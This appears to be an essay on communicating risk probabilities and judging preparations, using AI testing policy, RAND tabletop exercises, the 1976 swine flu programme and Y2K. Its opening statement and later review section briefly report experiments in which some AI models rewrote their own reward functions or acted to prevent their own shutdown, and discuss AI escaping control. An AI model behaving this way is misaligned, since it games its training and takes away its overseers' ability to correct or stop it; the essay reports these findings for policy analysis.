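> We think there is a 2 to 10% chance that, within five years, developers will lose control of an AI system and it will do at least £200 billion of damage. In experiments, some models have rewritten their own reward functions or acted to prevent their own shutdown. The situations were artificial, and nobody has shown that a model could do such damage in the real world. Testing every advanced model would cost £100 million and might avert about 5% of the damage, so it is worth the money if the chance is above 1%. We will propose less testing if models stop behaving this way in more realistic experiments, and stricter controls if one resists correction in ordinary use.

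The 1% comes from the break-even rule, since £100 million is 1% of 5% of £200 billion. The planner's whole range is above it.

The number comes in the first sentence because readers give most weight to what they see first and journalists are most likely to quote that sentence. "A 2 to 10% chance" works better than "unlikely". In experiments by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, a numerical range drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did.

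The planner also has to define the event. Budescu and colleagues point out that people who agree on the probability of a "large abrupt" change can still disagree about the forecast because they differ on what counts as large. "Loss of control" is at least as vague, so the rewritten version specifies the damage and the period. It also mentions that the experiments were artificial, because Budescu and colleagues recommend saying where the uncertainty comes from.

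Planners who have no probability range they are willing to defend can write, "We cannot give a probability that most experts would accept, but the tests are worth their cost if the chance is above 1%." They then have to explain why they think the chance is above 1%. A reader who sees only one number may take it for the estimate, but that mistake would understate the planners' view of the risk rather than exaggerate it.

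The rewritten statement is about seven times as long as the original, which is too long for a newspaper headline. Planners should therefore write the short version themselves, for example "Even a 1% chance of losing control of AI would justify testing it". When they revise their estimate, they should publish the old and new figures together, using the same statistic (such as the median) for the same event, so that readers don't have to infer the change from a title.

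## Testing a plan beforehand and judging it afterwards

A government can have a budget, a trigger and a careful statement of the risk, and still find in the first week of a crisis that nobody knows who has the authority to give orders. Planners can find some faults like this in advance by rehearsing the crisis and checking the plan's assumptions.

### Rehearsing a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people decide how they would respond to an invented crisis. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the meeting, and the group discusses possible responses and recommends one to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion project to build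 artificial general intelligence within a year, while an American company claims to have it already. Girven, who works on the exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus. It causes a global pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

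The participants' recommendations depended on their answers to a few questions. Does AI only add to existing biological threats, or does it change them completely? Should the government restrict AI models or act against the people who might misuse them? What would deter an attacker, and what would make the conflict worse? How much scientific and commercial progress should be given up for security? Among new capabilities, participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

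These results can help a government decide what to study. If officials would restrict AI models only because they think restrictions work, researchers can examine that belief before a crisis. Early warning would also help against a natural pandemic, so the government has a reason to pay for it even if no AI ever designs a virus.

But the exercises cannot show how probable such a virus is, because RAND's researchers chose it. The participants' preference for surveillance also does not show that it would detect the virus in time or be worth its cost. Each session takes about two hours, whereas officials in a real pandemic would have to work for months while people died and newspapers criticised them.

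Running more exercises solves only part of this. Girven reports 52 runs across nine scenarios, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. More runs show how much responses vary between groups, but every group that plays a scenario starts from the same invented facts, and the crisis always happens. A government that expects its preparation to go unused most of the time should also rehearse a future in which no crisis comes, including what ministers will say after five years without one.

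### Checking the assumptions

Planners can also list everything that must be true for the plan to work, then ask, for each item, what the plan would be worth if that item were false. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study of an American vaccination programme, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) recommend publishing such a list before the decision so that people can return to it later.

Suppose a government wants to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Using the figures from the earlier break-even example, the tests should avert 40% of the loss and are worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2.5%. But this assumes that companies give the testers access, that the tests detect the danger, and that ministers act on the results. If any of these fails, the tests avert nothing. If each has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 51%. On average, the tests would then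 avert about 20% of the loss, and the break-even probability would rise to 4.9%.

Planners can also use the list to improve the plan. A law that guaranteed access would remove one of the three doubts and lower the break-even probability to 3.9%. One American health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that the vaccination planners had mainly needed to spend a day together working out what could go wrong.

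### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus normally found in pigs. Thirteen fell ill and one died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had been infected. The virus resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. By March, however, investigators had found no spread outside the camp.

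On 10 March, the government's expert advisers on vaccination met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. They agreed that a pandemic was possible. Neustadt and Fineberg later learned that most of them had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued about numbers at the meeting. Over the next two weeks, officials stated the claim more strongly as it passed to higher levels of government.

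| Person and date | Claim |
|---|---|
| Most of the advisers, 10 March | A 2 to 20% chance of a pandemic, in private |
| David Sencer, director of the CDC, 13 March | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| David Mathews, health secretary, 15 March | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| President Gerald Ford, 24 March | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, though nobody knew how serious |

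Mathews had combined two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each outcome had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500. Mathews treated both as certain and doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled.

When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was "unknown". Mathews concluded that it was at least above zero, and that this was enough reason to act, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to bother. Sencer thought giving a number was unscientific and was proud of refusing to do it. But without a number, Mathews could not distinguish a 2% risk from a 50% risk.

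In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar blame a member of Mathews's staff for bringing up the 1918 pandemic, which they say the CDC had deliberately played down. Sencer's own memo weakens this defence, because its second point was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic.

The government also made two decisions together. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an order within about two weeks, before farmers slaughtered the roosters. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but Sencer asked in his memo for a single "go or no go" decision on making it and giving it to 213 million people. He and his staff thought stockpiling would fail because air travellers could spread the virus across the country in days, while a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune.

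One of the advisers, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have ordered the vaccine at once and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, before vaccinating everyone. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have finished the vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak. That could still have been too late for many people if the virus had spread as fast as Sencer feared, so his worry was reasonable. But he should have weighed it against the risks of vaccinating a whole country against a disease that might not come.

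Several of the programme's other assumptions also failed.

| Assumption | What happened | What the plan was then worth |
|---|---|---|
| One dose protects each person | Children needed two, and there was enough suitable vaccine for one child in twelve | Little to most children |
| Manufacturers will supply the vaccine under ordinary contracts | They refused until Congress protected them from lawsuits, and vaccination began only on 1 October | Nothing if the pandemic had come in the summer |
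| About 95% of people accept the vaccine | In August, 53% intended to; about a fifth did | Less than a quarter of the intended coverage |
| The vaccine has no serious side effects | Some people developed a rare paralysis | Worth the risk only if swine flu was spreading |
| A pandemic may come | Almost no further cases appeared | No protection anyone needed |

More than 40 million civilians received the vaccine in about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Sencer and Millar give a total of 45 million people. In November, doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, there was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimate one death for every two million people vaccinated, or a little over 20 deaths. The government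 suspended the programme on 16 December.

Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. They point out that the programme's direct cost was only $137 million, far less than the cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a much weaker one for giving it to people before the virus had spread, and they concede that this decision is open to serious question. Waiting to give the vaccine would have spared people the side effects, though it would have saved little money, because the vaccine itself made up $100 million of Sencer's original $134 million estimate.

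### The year 2000 computer fault

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting this fault, known as the millennium bug or Y2K. Estimates of the worldwide cost vary widely. The Conversation gives about $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives nearly £400 billion, roughly twice as much at the exchange rate of the time.

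When the year 2000 came, there were only minor problems. The CFO credits the work of thousands of people. Quiggin (2017) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country cannot settle this disagreement, because we would expect one whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or the danger had always been small. Countries that did little are more informative, since a serious danger should have caused trouble there.

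Many experts expected trouble in countries such as Italy and Russia. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that governments warned people not to travel there and withdrew non-essential embassy staff. Both countries escaped serious disruption. South Korea, which The Conversation lists among the countries that reportedly did little to prepare, was fine too.

Defenders of the spending offer two explanations. The CFO argues that Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This helps explain Russia but not Italy. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, points out that American firms dominated the design of hardware and software, so repairs made in the United States often fixed the problem for the whole world. Italy could therefore benefit from work that Americans had paid for.

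Rankin's explanation is plausible for shared software, but it does not cover programs that Italian firms wrote for themselves. The explanation also means we can learn little from the comparison about whether the first repairs were worthwhile. The comparison is better evidence against the later spending, when each organisation checked everything it owned.

Quiggin thinks the best policy in most cases was to "fix on failure", repairing systems only when they went wrong. The break-even rule shows when this makes sense. Suppose checking a system costs £1,000 and an unchecked system has a 5% chance of failing. If a failure would cost £5,000, the expected loss is £250 and the owner should wait. If a failure would shut down a hospital and cost £1 million, the expected loss is £50,000 and the owner should check. Much of the spending could therefore have been wasteful even if some of it prevented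 disasters.

Planners also had some evidence before 1 January 2000. Computers were already making calculations involving dates in 2000 and later, and the consultancy Gartner suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000 began. As 1999 went by without a serious incident, a minority of observers predicted that even unprepared countries would be fine. Organisations could have responded by dropping their least important checks, and we can criticise those that didn't without relying on what happened on 1 January.

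### Outcome bias

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments with students (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988).

In one experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

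Another experiment used bets, so that participants could not suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome he missed also affected ratings of the safe choice, which scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People who pay for a defence are in a similar position when the danger never appears, because everyone can see that they would have done better without it.

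The bias also appeared in a further experiment that counted only the ratings of people who thought the outcome should not matter. But in the first experiment, students gave both versions of a case the same rating 46% of the time. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected their ratings.

Baron and Hershey think that we should sometimes take outcomes into account. If we don't know what the decision-makers knew, a bad result is some evidence that they were careless. Results can also improve our estimates for the next decision of the same kind. But a result that nobody could have known in advance cannot make the original decision better or worse. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest analysing it again from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time.

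### A fair review

A review of a preparation can do this by asking four questions:

1. What did the planners know, and did they report it accurately?
2. Was the probability they could defend above the break-even point?
3. What useful things did the preparation leave behind, and what damage did it do?
4. Did the planners change or stop the plan when the evidence changed?

The 1976 programme does badly on the first question. The advisers' range of 2 to 20% was a reasonable summary of poor evidence, but it never reached the president.

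The second question has a less obvious answer. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. Experts thought that flu vaccines prevented about 60 to 80% of cases. If we take 70%, and assume that 95% of people accepted the vaccine in time, the programme would have averted about two thirds of the loss. At a cost of $137 million, it would have broken even if the probability of an epidemic was about 3.4%. If only 53% accepted, the break-even probability would have been about 6.2%. Many of the advisers could therefore have supported the programme on their own estimates, though not those whose estimates were near 2%.

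This rough calculation leaves out side effects, and vaccinating everyone could be better than doing nothing without being the best option. Schoenbaum and colleagues assumed that buying and giving the vaccine would cost about a dollar a person, which adds up to more than the programme's federal budget. They found that, with a 10% chance of an epidemic, offering the vaccine to the whole population did not give the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The study appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began.

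The programme left behind a better system for detecting side effects and made Congress address who pays when a vaccine injures someone. It also damaged the CDC's reputation, which Neustadt and Fineberg thought could make people slower to believe the agency's next warning.

Officials were right to stop in December, when they had found a side effect and almost no swine flu. They had also reconsidered the programme in June and July, but without a list of assumptions to check. Ford started the programme because a pandemic was possible, and in July it was still possible. A planner who relies on possibility alone never has a reason to stop, since new evidence can make a harm much less likely without making it impossible.

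### An AI preparation ten years on

In a hypothetical December 2036, transformative AI has not arrived and no AI system has escaped control. In 2026, a government adopted the testing programme from the earlier example of careful wording. The programme cost £100 million for five years and broke even at a 1% chance of disaster in that time. The planners put the chance at 2 to 10%. The government renewed the programme in 2031 at the same price, and a newspaper now says that it wasted £200 million on science fiction.

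The reviewers should start with what forecasters believed in 2026. Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026 gave a 24% chance that the AI he was describing would arrive after January 2037. Ord's median was 2038, so he thought it slightly more likely than not that transformative AI would still be absent in 2036. Ten years without it would be unsurprising on Ord's forecast and quite possible on Kokotajlo's. The reviewers could then reasonably trust Ord's forecast more, but the absence of transformative AI would not show that the government had been foolish to prepare.

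The lack of a disaster would be even weaker evidence against the planners' estimate. The chance of two safe five-year periods was 96% if the true risk was 2% per period, and still 81% if it was 10%. Since the planners' entire range was above 1%, the 2026 decision was sound, provided they had good grounds for that range and for how much they expected the tests to help.

The 2031 renewal needs a separate judgement. The planners had promised to propose less testing if, in more realistic experiments, models no longer resisted shutdown or rewrote their own rewards. Suppose researchers ran those experiments, the behaviour disappeared, and the planners' estimate fell to 0.5%. That is below the break-even point, so the government should have cut the programme, and the second £100 million looks like a mistake.

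The programme's other benefits could reverse this verdict. If the testers also found ordinary faults that would have cost the public £60 million every five years, the net cost of renewal was only £40 million and the break-even probability was 0.4%, so renewing at 0.5% was justified. The reviewers should ask for evidence of the £60 million and check whether a cheaper programme would have found the same faults, because officials defending a preparation that went unused have reason to exaggerate its side benefits.

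A different preparation might fail the review even if starting it was sensible. Suppose the government had also spent £1 billion a year on a crash programme that could help only if transformative AI arrived by 2030. A high enough probability of early arrival could have justified starting the programme, but still paying for it in 2032 would be unjustified unless the government had found a new use for it.

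The reviewers would also need to consider whether the tests had prevented a disaster. Comparing countries that tested models with countries that did not could mislead them in the same way as the Y2K comparison. Companies sell the same models in many countries, so a fault that British testers found might be corrected everywhere. Better evidence would be a record of each dangerous behaviour that testers found before release, with an assessment of whether the company would have caught it anyway.

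If the testers found nothing dangerous in ten years, either the models were safe or the tests were poor. The government could find out which by occasionally giving the testers a model with a known fault and seeing whether they found it. It would have to start this in 2026, and publish its probability estimates and assumptions then too, because by 2036 few people will remember how uncertain the decade looked before they knew how it turned out.
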